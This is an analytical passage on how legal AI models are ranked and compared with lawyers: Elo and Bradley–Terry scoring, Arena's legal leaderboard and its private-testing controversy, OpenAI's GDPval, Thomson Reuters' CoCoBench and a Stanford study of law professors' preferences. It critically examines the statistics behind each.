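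A fixed K also limits how precise the scores can become. When K is 20, the scores of two equally good models will typically differ by about 60 points, however many votes come in. When K is 4, they will typically differ by about 26 points. Main expects Certera's margin of error to narrow as users cast more votes, but under this method it would eventually stop narrowing.

### Taiwanese bar-exam essays

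A small academic project shows how hard such scores can be to interpret. For *Semantic Evaluation of Legal Essay Reasoning with Transfer-Learned LLMs* (2026), Yu and Shao had eight law students compare answers to ten Taiwanese civil-law essay questions on a web page. The answers came from five versions of a small language model. One had no extra training, and the other four were trained, with different settings, on bar-exam questions and model answers. Each student compared two random pairs per question, for a total of 160 votes. Every version started with a rating of 1500, and K was 20.

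The two versions trained on the material ten times came first and second. The untrained version came third, ahead of the two trained on it 100 times. This pattern fits the authors' explanation that too much training on a small collection made the essays worse. The order of the top two is much less certain. Each version appeared in about 64 comparisons, which gives a margin of roughly ±85 Elo points even if all the votes were independent. A law professor who had earlier scored answers to four other questions gave the runner-up a higher average than the winner.

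Every version's scores had a standard deviation of less than 4% of their average, which Yu and Shao took as a sign of stability. But 4% of the starting score of 1500 is 60 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 59–41 one. The percentage also depends on the starting score, which is arbitrary. If every version had started at 500, the same 60 points would have been 12%.

Yu and Shao's stopping rule has a similar weakness. They planned to stop updating the scores once they changed by less than one point in two successive rounds, or when the votes ran out. If a round means one vote, scores can change that little at K = 20 only when a model more than 500 points ahead wins. Yu and Shao present the ranking as exploratory and suggest recruiting practising lawyers and judges for future versions.

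### Fitting all the votes together

The alternative is to fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Ameli and colleagues' version uses only the number of wins, losses and ties for each pair of models, so the order of the votes has no effect, and there is no K-factor to choose.

Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of how much the choice of ranking method matters. University of Michigan researchers gave four methods part of the votes from Chatbot Arena and from a data set of their own, then checked the rankings against win rates in the votes they had held back. Elo's rankings depended heavily on its settings, as did those from Markov chains, a technique Google uses to rank web pages. Bradley–Terry has no such settings, and Chatbot Arena had already switched to it in December 2023.

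The Michigan team found Bradley–Terry accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. The method can correct for an uneven schedule but still needs enough votes for each model. A new model that wins most of its first 50 comparisons may get a very high score through luck. Glicko, a method used in e-sports, gave the most consistent rankings when the numbers were uneven. It also tracks the uncertainty in each competitor's score. A site using Bradley–Terry can address much of this problem by publishing margins of error and leaving models out of the ranking until they have more votes.

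Fitting all the lawyers' votes together seems the better choice for Certera, which adds new models within days of their release. The seeded results would need a separate ranking, because otherwise they would keep affecting the lawyers' ranking indefinitely.

### How many votes a ranking needs

If two models are about equally popular, the number of independent votes needed for a 95% margin of ±5 percentage points is

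$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.$$

Even 384 votes would often fail to identify the better model. If lawyers prefer model A in 55% of cases, 384 votes have only about an even chance of ruling out a tie. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 votes. Detecting smaller differences takes far more, since a margin of error of ±1 point requires about 9,600 votes.

These figures assume independent votes, but on an open site some lawyers will vote once and others will return every day. If any one lawyer's votes again have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement for ±5 points becomes:

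| Votes per lawyer | Total votes needed | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 10 | 730 | 73 |
| 30 | about 1,500 | 50 |
| 100 | about 4,200 | 42 |

With fewer than 39 lawyers, no number of votes would be enough. Uneven participation also greatly reduces precision. If four enthusiasts cast 48 votes each and 192 other lawyers cast one each, the 384 votes give only about as much precision as 115 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about ±9 points.

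Certera's 55 models form 1,485 possible pairs, so collecting 384 votes on each pair would take about 570,000 votes. Bradley–Terry needs far fewer because it compares two models using their votes against other models as well as against each other. About 10,600 independent votes, spread evenly, would put each model in 384 comparisons and give its score a margin of error of roughly ±35 Elo points. Percipient's planned rankings by context would need more votes, about five times as many for five separate fields at the same precision.

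### Arena's legal category

Arena has far more votes than a specialist site is likely to attract, and it also publishes rankings by occupation. Its Legal & Government table for 23 December 2025, part of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), lists 274,108 votes and 265 models. The leading model, from Google, scored 1513 ± 34 based on only 326 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from first to thirteenth. Another Google model, in eighth place, had 5,307 votes and a margin of ±9. Ten models could have ranked first, including a Baidu model listed twentieth, whose range extended down to sixty-second.

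The runner-up was seven points behind the leader. By a rough calculation, deleting eight or nine of the leader's wins would have reversed their order. Those wins are a tiny part of the table's total votes, but the security of the leader's position depends on how many votes the leader itself had. Large vote totals can therefore make a leaderboard look more settled than it is, especially when new models enter near the top.

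Arena sorts its occupational rankings by the subject of the prompt, not by the voter's job, according to its help page (Arena, 2026). A vote from a tenant asking about an eviction notice could therefore count towards the legal ranking. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 comparisons from Scale AI's voting platform and found that people's professions, as well as their topics, strongly shaped which models they preferred. Certera's checks on voters therefore add information that sorting prompts cannot provide.

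The selection of prompts can change a ranking considerably. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 was five points behind Grok 4.1 in the general ranking but 105 points ahead in the ranking for difficult prompts from expert users. Its predicted share of votes against Grok was 49% in the general ranking and 65% in the expert one. The expert prompts covered many subjects, so this does not show which model lawyers would choose, but it is a good reason not to rely on a general ranking for legal work.

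### Private testing and the scores that nobody sees

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns what AI companies do before a model appears on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they did not like. One company had tested 27. (Cohere's own models compete on Arena, so it has an interest in the matter.)

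Choosing the version with the highest score favours versions that scored well by luck. If 20 equally good versions each receive a noisy score, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above their true strength. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 100 Elo points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that this result depends entirely on how much noise the simulation assumes, and estimates that the gain is about a tenth as large.

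The reply seems closer to correct about the effect of luck alone. With 2,000 votes per version, the expected gain from luck is about 15 points. A gain of 100 points would require scores as uncertain as those based on about 40 votes each. But some versions will suit Arena's voters better than others, and the company can keep whichever does best. New votes will correct a lucky score, but a version that the company has tuned to voters' tastes will keep benefiting.

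This had already gone wrong with Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, Arena said that the version Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The statement is reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). Someone who chose Llama 4 from the original ranking would have downloaded a different version from the one ranked. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to its ranking.

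Arena said in reply to the paper that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases and tries to meet every company's request for testing. According to The Decoder, it also disputed that entering several versions automatically brings an advantage. LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state openly that companies may test several versions and to mark retired models. It would also label a released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

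That last change deals well with luck, but it does less to address Willison's objection to Arena's first reply, which was that private testing encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about their failed attempts. Arena partly remedies this by releasing its ranking code and data from the site under its published policy, so outsiders can check some of its work.

Percipient may soon face the same problem. It already sells evaluation data and expert feedback to AI companies, and Main hopes to offer them Certera for testing models before release. A company could then test several versions of a model and release the one lawyers liked best. Percipient could reduce the problem by publishing how many versions each company tested and by scoring the released model only on new votes.

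## GDPval and CoCoBench: AI output compared with a lawyer's work

Arena and Certera rank AI models against one another, so the top model could still write worse memos than most lawyers do. Evaluators can test this by asking graders to compare the AI's document with a professional's. If graders prefer the AI's memo to the lawyer's in 30% of comparisons one year and 60% the next, AI has improved against a fixed standard. Harvey did this on a small scale when it included lawyers' short answers in its EDGAR tests. OpenAI and Thomson Reuters have done it with longer pieces of work.

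The meaning of such a win rate depends on who wrote the human documents. Suppose graders prefer a system's memos to a typical associate's 60% of the time, and prefer a leading specialist's memos to the same associate's 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the system would win only about 39% of comparisons with the specialist. A vendor could truthfully describe the system as better or worse than a lawyer, depending on which lawyer it was compared with.

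### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared the company's models with those of Anthropic, Google and xAI on work from 44 occupations, including law. The full collection has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The main results come from a public subset of 220, which includes only five tasks for lawyers.

Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks. Some had worked at law firms including Kirkland & Ellis, Paul Weiss and White & Case. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document the professional produced in response. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), these documents are either real work product or closely modelled on it. Each task then went through about five rounds of review, in which someone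 from the same occupation confirmed that another professional could complete it with the material supplied.

The person who wrote the human answer also wrote the request, and so had the advantage of knowing exactly what it meant, while the AI models had to infer its meaning from the text and files.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the documents. They read the request, the reference files and the unlabelled documents, judged whether the AI's document was better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with five minutes in de la Roche's example of a Harvey run. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

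The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing. They acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models from the text. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

### Ties and disagreements

Ties have a large effect on GDPval scores. Graders rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, as good as or better than the human document in 47.6% of comparisons, and preferred the human document in the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI's leaderboard also has a stricter measure that counts only wins.

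Suppose the AI wins 40 comparisons in 100, the human wins 40, and 20 are ties. The AI's win rate is 40%, its share of wins and ties is 60%, and its score with each tie counted as half a win is 50%. The human's three figures are identical, so each side matches or beats the other 60% of the time. If a score counts ties as full wins, an even contest with any ties comes out above 50%, so a score of 50% does not mean the AI performs as well as the human.

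Graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The formula gives full credit when two graders make the same choice and half credit when one records a tie and the other names a winner:

$$\text{agreement} = \text{average of } 1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

where each H is 1 if that grader preferred the AI's document, 0 for the human's and ½ for a tie. This is raw agreement, and some of it would happen by chance. If graders chose at random, picking the human's document 55% of the time, the AI's 35% and a tie 10%, they would score 52.5%. On those assumptions, 70.8% corresponds to a chance-corrected figure of about 0.39. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha because their scores are ordered, although both statistics have versions for ordered scores.

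The researchers also asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's document. Re-rating GPT-5's wins would presumably have reversed some of those too, so this does not mean that its true score was much higher.

### The results for lawyers

The GDPval paper charts win rates by occupation, but its text gives no figure for lawyers. Even an exact figure would be weak evidence. Five tasks with nine comparisons each make 45 comparisons per model, which would give a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points if the comparisons were independent. But the nine comparisons for a task share one request and one human document, and a correlation of 0.2 between them would widen the margin to about ±24 points. A model that scored 45% on the lawyers' tasks could easily be well behind or well ahead of lawyers on legal work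 in general.

The overall ranking is also an unsafe substitute, since it partly reflects how the documents looked. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 46% of comparisons when the document was a PDF but only 14% when it was plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. The plain-text tasks also came from a different mix of occupations, so the file type may not explain the whole difference. Still, a litigator who mostly wants sound argument in plain prose has little reason to follow a ranking that partly rewards slide layout.

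### Later scores and who gave them

Scores have risen quickly since then. On a poster for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons with industry experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If those figures are comparable with the first ones, the share of comparisons that the human document won outright fell from 52.4% to 15.1% in about seven months.

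The April announcement does not specify who did the grading, so the results may not be comparable. Besides human experts, OpenAI has an AI judge built on GPT-5. In the original study, it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and the researchers note that AI models often favour their own answers. In 2025, OpenAI said the judge was not yet reliable enough to replace experts. The improvement is too large for a change of grader to explain fully, particularly as the poster's 74% lies between the two results, but small gaps between models in the April table are weak evidence of a real difference.

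*GDPval-AA v2.1*, a separate version by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks newer models by Elo score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, nine points ahead of Muse Wonder Full. That gap implies that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. These scores alone don't give a win rate against human professionals.

However, once the leading models win nearly every comparison with the human documents, the test can no longer distinguish between those models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human documents with work from increasingly strong models, which would keep the ranking useful to developers but remove the comparison with a professional.

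### Thomson Reuters' CoCoBench

CoCoBench covers only legal work. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, built it to test its own AI product, CoCounsel Legal. According to *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026), it has hundreds of tasks, and more than 100 legal experts contributed to it. Each task comes with supporting documents and a "gold-standard" response that attorneys drafted and reviewed. In one task, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants to know what defences it might have. The system gets only the complaint, and must research the law and write a memo for the client. Jon Faria, a former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis, wrote this task.

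Alexander (August 2026) reported in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that attorneys judged CoCounsel's work stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. The attorneys assessed correctness, completeness, readability and whether the work as a whole was fit for professional use. Thomson Reuters estimated that a lawyer would need six hours for the average task, and CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes.

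Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability at Thomson Reuters, describes the reviewers only as experienced attorneys. The post does not give their number or employer, or state whether they knew which answer was CoCounsel's, so the comparison may not have been blind. If it wasn't, any reviewers who worked for Thomson Reuters might have favored CoCounsel because they wanted the product to do well, or favored the lawyer's memo out of respect for a colleague.

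The post also omits how the reviewers rated the other 60% of tasks. If they preferred the reference answer on all of them, CoCounsel lost by 60 to 40. If they rated the two answers equal on 20% of tasks, the result was 40 to 40, and if they did so on 40%, CoCounsel won by 40 to 20. GDPval's measure, which counts wins and ties, would give 40%, 60% and 80% in these three cases, so "nearly 40%" cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures. The figure is also subject to sampling error. If the reviewers preferred CoCounsel's answer on 19 tasks out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%.

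Alexander does not explain how the company selected the 50 tasks. He wrote in an earlier post that Thomson Reuters considers no new capability ready until it improves results on CoCoBench. This is sensible engineering, but it means the company developed CoCounsel using the benchmark on which it then reported success, and the product may do less well on unfamiliar work. Alexander ends the August post by claiming that "the leaderboard changes" when evaluators test AI on realistic legal work, but he gives no scores for competing products.

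If the 40% figure is right, it is also a problem for Thomson Reuters' automated scoring, which compares a system's answer with the attorneys' ideal response. Thomson Reuters (2024) gave an example from an earlier version, in which an AI judge checked an answer about assigning a contract after a merger. The short answer was "Yes, with notice" instead of "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice", and the judge sensibly rated the difference as minor. This method works when the reference is the best available answer, but if CoCounsel's memo is better, for instance because it includes a defence that the expert missed, an automated judge may mark the improvement as an error.

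### Why a 50% win rate does not make AI and lawyers interchangeable

An AI system whose documents win half of their comparisons with lawyers' documents could be winning every short task and losing every long one. A firm therefore can't infer from the 50% average that the system could replace a lawyer on all of these assignments. In GDPval, the models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and they declined steadily as tasks got longer.

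The lawyers and the AI systems also each submitted a single finished document and could not ask the client questions or revise the work after a reply. OpenAI acknowledges that a lawyer might need to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. GDPval omits that stage because the request already specifies what to produce. Its tasks also exclude work that depends on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find information in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

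Outside commentators have made similar points. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models appeared to do worse in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

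As with Harvey's votes, a win rate does not measure how bad the losing documents are. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing documents as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of the losing documents were catastrophic, meaning they would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. If a system lost half its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, it would produce 15 catastrophic documents in every 1,000. The study has no such ratings for the human documents that lost, so it cannot show whether professionals make these mistakes less often.

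A careful firm would therefore have a lawyer check everything, which takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for a professional who tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the AI's version is worse:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w)H.$$

Here M is the AI's working time, R the review time, w the AI's win rate and H the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 and H was 404. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%, even though GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the professional. A 50% win rate would raise the saving to 22%. If the win rate were below about 28%, using the AI would take longer than working without it.

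These estimates assume that the professional starts again after every loss, which is pessimistic because experts considered about half of GPT-5's losing documents acceptable. They also assume that the reviewer always notices a bad document, which is optimistic, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Thomson Reuters' comparison of eight minutes with six hours leaves out review time. It implies a time saving of about 98%, but if a lawyer needed two hours to check and correct CoCounsel's memo, the saving would be about 64%.

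## The Stanford study of law professors' preferences

OpenAI and Thomson Reuters both had products at stake in the comparisons they ran. In May 2026 a group of academics published a similar comparison, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026), with no outside funding. They asked contracts professors whether they would rather give a student a fellow professor's answer or an AI model's. The professors chose the AI model's answer about three times in four.

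Julian Nyarko, the Stanford law professor who led the study, gave contracts students an AI tutor in autumn 2024. Nyarko recalls in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that the teaching team had to monitor every exchange and step in when the tutor got something wrong, which happened fairly often. Before offering a tutor again the following year, Nyarko wanted to know whether newer models could answer students without supervision, and the study grew out of that question.

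### How the professors wrote and judged the answers

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught first-year contracts from one casebook (a textbook built around court decisions) in the previous four years. Sixteen took part, from 14 US law schools. Compared with the full 60, they were more likely to teach at a top-14 school (38% versus 22%) and to have tenure (94% versus 83%). They also appear to be co-authors of the paper, because Salinas and colleagues list exactly 16 authors from 14 institutions other than Stanford, including the three who wrote the casebook. The professors therefore knew what the study was about, and those who volunteer for a project like this may be more open to AI than those who decline.

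Each professor first submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, with a model answer to each. The researchers chose 40 of these questions, ten in each of four categories: recalling cases or statutes, explaining doctrine, hypotheticals, and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke" when the swimmers are halfway there. A policy question asks why contract law disfavours punitive damages. The professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer and only ten as depending on a vague standard or lacking a clear rule, although the paper presents law as a field without an answer key.

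Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written, spending no more than three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. This produced 153 answers. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, and Google's NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model but bases its answers on documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The researchers told both systems to answer as a contracts professor would in office hours, without bullet points and without sounding as if they had done research.

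The researchers matched the length of the AI answers to the model answers that professors wrote in the first round. Those averaged about 90 words, with the middle half between 50 and 108 and the longest at 155. The instructions therefore asked the AI models for 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and allowed up to 155 if the question needed it. This prevented the AI models from winning with page-long essays, but the two answers in a pair could still differ in length. About a quarter of the professors' model answers had fewer than 50 words, the minimum requested from the AI models.

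The researchers also gave all the answers the same typography and formatting. They kept opening compliments such as "great question", which are associated with chatbots, because many of the professors had written them too. Nyarko says the team deleted the occasional introduction in which a model described itself as an AI and advised hiring a lawyer.

Such giveaways matter because lawyers may mark down work they believe a machine wrote. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found that lawyers and law students consistently rated documents labelled as human work higher for correctness. If some professors recognised the AI answers and shared this bias, the AI win rate would have been higher with perfect blinding. No professor told the researchers that they could spot the AI answers, but Nyarko accepts that some may have recognised them.

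In August 2025 the professors voted on a web page that showed two answers side by side in random order. They chose the one they would rather give to a first-year student, considering clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching but deciding on their overall judgment. Each pair set an AI answer against either a professor's answer or another AI answer, and no professor judged their own work. In trial runs each choice took about 45 seconds, whereas a GDPval comparison took more than an hour. The professors cast 2,918 votes on 754 different pairs, or nearly four votes per pair.

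### How often the AI answers won

The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers, with Gemini winning 75.92% and NotebookLM 74.75%. Nyarko had expected the AI models to rank in the top third of the professors. The AI models' advantage was similar in all four categories, with Gemini winning 74% of comparisons on hypotheticals and 77% on cases and statutes. It was also similar for questions with and without a clear answer, although some of those groups were small.

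These figures contain no ties because the professors had to choose an answer even when they had no clear preference. Such choices pull the win rate towards 50%. If, for example, the professors saw no real difference in a fifth of the pairs and split those votes evenly, the AI answers won about 82% of the rest.

All 16 professors chose the AI answers more often than their colleagues' answers. The median professor did so 75.81% of the time and the most sceptical 56%. With 200 votes, the 95% interval around that 56% would run from about 49% to 63%, so this professor may have had no real preference. Still, the overall result clearly did not come from a few enthusiasts. Salinas and colleagues checked whether the professors whose own answers did best were harder to impress and found no clear pattern, though with 16 judges they could have detected only a strong one.

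The professors' answers varied widely in how often they beat the AI answers. One professor's answers won 2.96% of their comparisons with AI answers, while another's won 51.15%. The judges never compared two professors' answers directly, but the Bradley–Terry model implies that they would prefer the highest-scoring professor's answers to the lowest-scoring professor's about 97% of the time. The AI models' 75% win rate therefore depends heavily on which professors took part. If all 16 had matched the highest-scoring one, it would have been about 50%. Each professor's score is also based on about ten answers, written in a few minutes each, so it is a poor guide to how well that person teaches.

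### Why the best professor ranks above NotebookLM

When the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, Gemini ranked first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, even though NotebookLM had a much higher raw win rate than the best professor (74.75% to 51.15%).

The raw win rates for NotebookLM and the best professor are misleading because their answers were compared with different sets of answers. NotebookLM's 74.75% comes from comparisons with all the professors, including some whose answers almost always lost. The best professor's answers were compared only with AI answers, which were consistently strong. Winning half of those comparisons is about as impressive as winning three-quarters of comparisons with professors in general.

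NotebookLM's 74.75% also leaves out its comparisons with Gemini, of which it won only 40.36%. The Bradley–Terry model includes them, which lowers NotebookLM's score. These comparisons alone would put Gemini 68 Elo points ahead. The two systems' results against the professors suggest a gap of only about 11 points, so the fitted gap should lie between those two figures.

Suppose it is 40 points, with Gemini on 1520 and NotebookLM on 1480. A professor who won exactly half of an equal number of comparisons with each would score 1500, halfway between them. The best professor won slightly more than half, which adds about eight points:

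$$R_{\text{professor}} \approx \frac{1520 + 1480}{2} + 400\log_{10}\frac{0.5115}{0.4885} \approx 1508.$$

The professor therefore ranks below Gemini and above NotebookLM. The order would be the same for any gap of more than about 16 points.

No ranking matches all the direct results, so the fitted ranking is a compromise. The best professor narrowly beat Gemini, Gemini beat NotebookLM by about 60 to 40, and NotebookLM did not lose to any professor, though it tied with one.

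There are also too few votes to rank the best professor and the two AI systems with confidence. Even if all 2,918 votes had involved a professor's answer, each professor would have averaged only about 182 comparisons, and the 95% interval around 51.15% would run from about 44% to 58%. The highest score among 16 professors is probably also partly due to luck. It is safer to say that the three did about equally well.

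### Answers the professors considered harmful

Besides voting, the professors could flag one or both answers as poor enough to harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged AI answers 3.53% of the time and professors' answers 12.06% of the time. The 95% intervals, 2.44–4.61% and 9.02–15.10%, do not overlap.

For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of professors who flagged it among those who saw it. If four professors saw an answer and one flagged it, the share was 25%, even if a professor saw it more than once. The percentages above are the averages of these shares across each AI system's or professor's answers.

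Individual professors' rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so a few people may account for much of the human average. Leaving out the professor with the highest rate would reduce that average to roughly 10%, still almost three times the AI figure. The best professors were at least as safe as the AI models.

A flag means that a professor thought an answer would mislead or hinder a student. It does not show that the answer was legally wrong, because the researchers did not separately check the answers for errors, even on questions with a clear answer. The pairing may also have made the professors' answers look worse, since each appeared beside an AI answer and a weak answer can seem more harmful beside a strong one.

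### Whether the professors shared a standard

Salinas and colleagues wanted to know whether the votes reflected a professional standard or just personal taste. Yale's Sarath Sanga, a co-author, describes that standard in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* as the one lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments. Professors who shared little more than a liking for AI answers would still agree fairly often, so the researchers looked for agreement beyond that level.

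They used pairs in which at least two professors had compared the same Gemini answer with the same human answer. Let K be the number of professors who voted on a pair and c the number who chose Gemini's answer. Observed agreement, A, is the share of all possible pairings of those professors in which both made the same choice. The researchers compared it with a lower bound, L:

$$A = 1 - \frac{2c(K-c)}{K(K-1)}, \qquad L = \left|1 - \frac{2c}{K}\right|.$$

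They found that average agreement was well above the bound on most questions, and concluded that the professors were applying a common standard.

But this bound is too low to represent agreement based on personal taste. If two professors each choose the AI answer 75% of the time, the bound is 50%, which they would reach only if they never both chose the human answer in the same comparison. If they voted independently, they would sometimes both choose it by chance, and would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

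The evidence is much weaker when measured against this benchmark. The last column of the table shows how far the professors' agreement exceeded the benchmark as a share of the maximum possible, calculated in the same way as kappa.

| Type of question | Observed agreement | Lower bound at a 75% AI win rate | Independent judges | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | about 77% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.39 |
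| Cases and statutes | about 68% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.15 |
| Doctrine | about 65% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.07 |
| Hypotheticals | about 65% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.07 |

Only the policy questions show substantially more agreement than independent voting would produce. The figure for cases and statutes falls from 0.15 to about 0.09 if the benchmark uses Gemini's actual win rate on those questions, 77.17%. Agreement was highest on policy, where one might expect professors to differ most, but with only ten questions in each category, this may be due to chance.

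The test also has a more basic flaw. A can never be lower than L, however the professors vote, and it is higher whenever each answer gets at least two votes. If four professors split two against two, two of the six possible pairs agree, so A is 33% while L is zero. If four professors tossed a coin for every vote, A would average 50% and L 37.5%, so by this test they would seem to share a professional standard.

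The spread of the professors' scores is better evidence. If the judges favoured AI answers but otherwise shared no view of quality, every professor's answers would have won roughly 25% of their comparisons, give or take six or seven points. The actual range was 3% to 51%. Judges also tended to choose a colleague's answer more often when that colleague had done well with the other judges. This finding is not circular, because the researchers left each judge's own votes out of the colleague's score. The professors evidently agreed to some extent about which answers were good, but this may be partly because they all liked longer ones.

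### Length and other features of the writing

To see how far style could explain the votes, the researchers measured seven features of each answer: length, readability, organisation, references to legal authority, nuance, confidence of tone, and "pedagogical support", meaning questions and other prompts that guide a student's thinking. They measured these from the words and grammar alone, without assessing whether an answer made sense. They then estimated how differences in the features affected the odds that a professor would choose answer A over answer B:

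$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k}).$$

Here x is an answer's score on feature k, and β is how strongly that feature affects the vote. Only three features had a statistically significant effect. The last column shows how often an answer would win if it scored one standard deviation higher on that feature and was otherwise the same.

| Feature | β | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
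| Length (on a logarithmic scale) | +0.634 | 65% |
| Pedagogical support | −0.371 | 41% |
| Readability | −0.262 | 43% |

Length had the largest effect, despite the word limits. Higher readability scores counted against an answer, perhaps because the formula gives higher scores to short words and sentences, and precise legal explanations often need longer ones.

The researchers then used the seven features to predict how likely the AI answer was to win each comparison with a professor's answer. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted AI win rate and checked the predictions against the actual votes. The AI answers generally won more often than predicted. The difference was largest in the group with the lowest predicted win rate, where the writing features helped the AI answers least.

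Salinas and colleagues reasonably conclude that these features explain only part of the AI models' advantage. The rest could reflect better legal analysis, but also polished sentences or well-chosen examples, which the seven features largely do not measure. On the other hand, some of the effect of length may come from content, since a longer answer has room for an exception that a shorter one leaves out. Nyarko's impression was that the AI answers were often more complete and covered unusual cases, while the professors tended to go straight to the point. Separating length from content would require an experiment that deliberately varies length.

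The time limit makes this harder to interpret. With three minutes and no books, a professor may have left out an exception they knew about. The results barely changed when the researchers removed the 14 answers on topics that were unfamiliar or had required research, but all the remaining answers were quick too. The study was meant to compare AI answers with what a professor would say to a student after class, and a professor's considered written opinion might do much better.

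### Criticisms and the researchers' replies

Some critics worry about having a shared standard at all. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a commentary on an education blog, argues that some of the best teaching happens when a professor rejects the consensus, and that AI tutors could make legal education more uniform. Panel voting does tend to favour conventional answers. If four professors love an unusual explanation and twelve prefer the standard one, the unusual one gets only 25% of the vote. The Stanford researchers suggest giving an AI tutor a professor's own notes or lecture transcripts, which could preserve some of that professor's approach.

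Supplying documents does not always help, however. NotebookLM had the casebook and still lost to Gemini, even on questions that the casebook covered. The researchers suggest that Gemini was already strong in first-year contract law and that the long text may have made it harder for NotebookLM to pick out the relevant passages. They also instructed NotebookLM, but not Gemini, to cite only cases in the casebook.

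The commentary also points out that the study covered only short answers in one subject. Nyarko is cautiously optimistic that the findings apply to other areas of law, because the AI models did about equally well on all four types of question. But Nyarko mentions an earlier study by a Stanford colleague, Lisa Ouellette, in which AI models did less well on intellectual property questions. Salinas and colleagues attribute such differences partly to method and partly to their own use of newer models that reason before answering. First-year contract law may also be unusually easy for AI models, because so many textbooks and court decisions explain it.

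The researchers did not measure whether students learned more from the AI answers, which is the study's most important limitation for a law school. In the writing-feature results, answers that asked questions and guided students tended to lose votes, although teaching research recommends both, and this gives some reason for caution. Nyarko also describes an experiment in which students who had AI help with one problem gave up sooner on the next, which they had to do without AI. The researchers call for randomised trials in real courses, and Nyarko says they are "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors". Nyarko plans to offer students a tutor for short questions while discouraging them from using AI for homework.

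The results may not carry over to longer legal documents either. Nyarko's team once asked a Claude model to draft a company charter from a term sheet, a short summary of an investment deal. The draft looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts, but a colleague who specialises in venture financing called it "total trash". If Nyarko had been voting on that draft, he might well have chosen it. The drafts improved a lot after the team supplied industry templates and broke the work into steps.

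## JudgmentBench: comparisons tested against rubric scores

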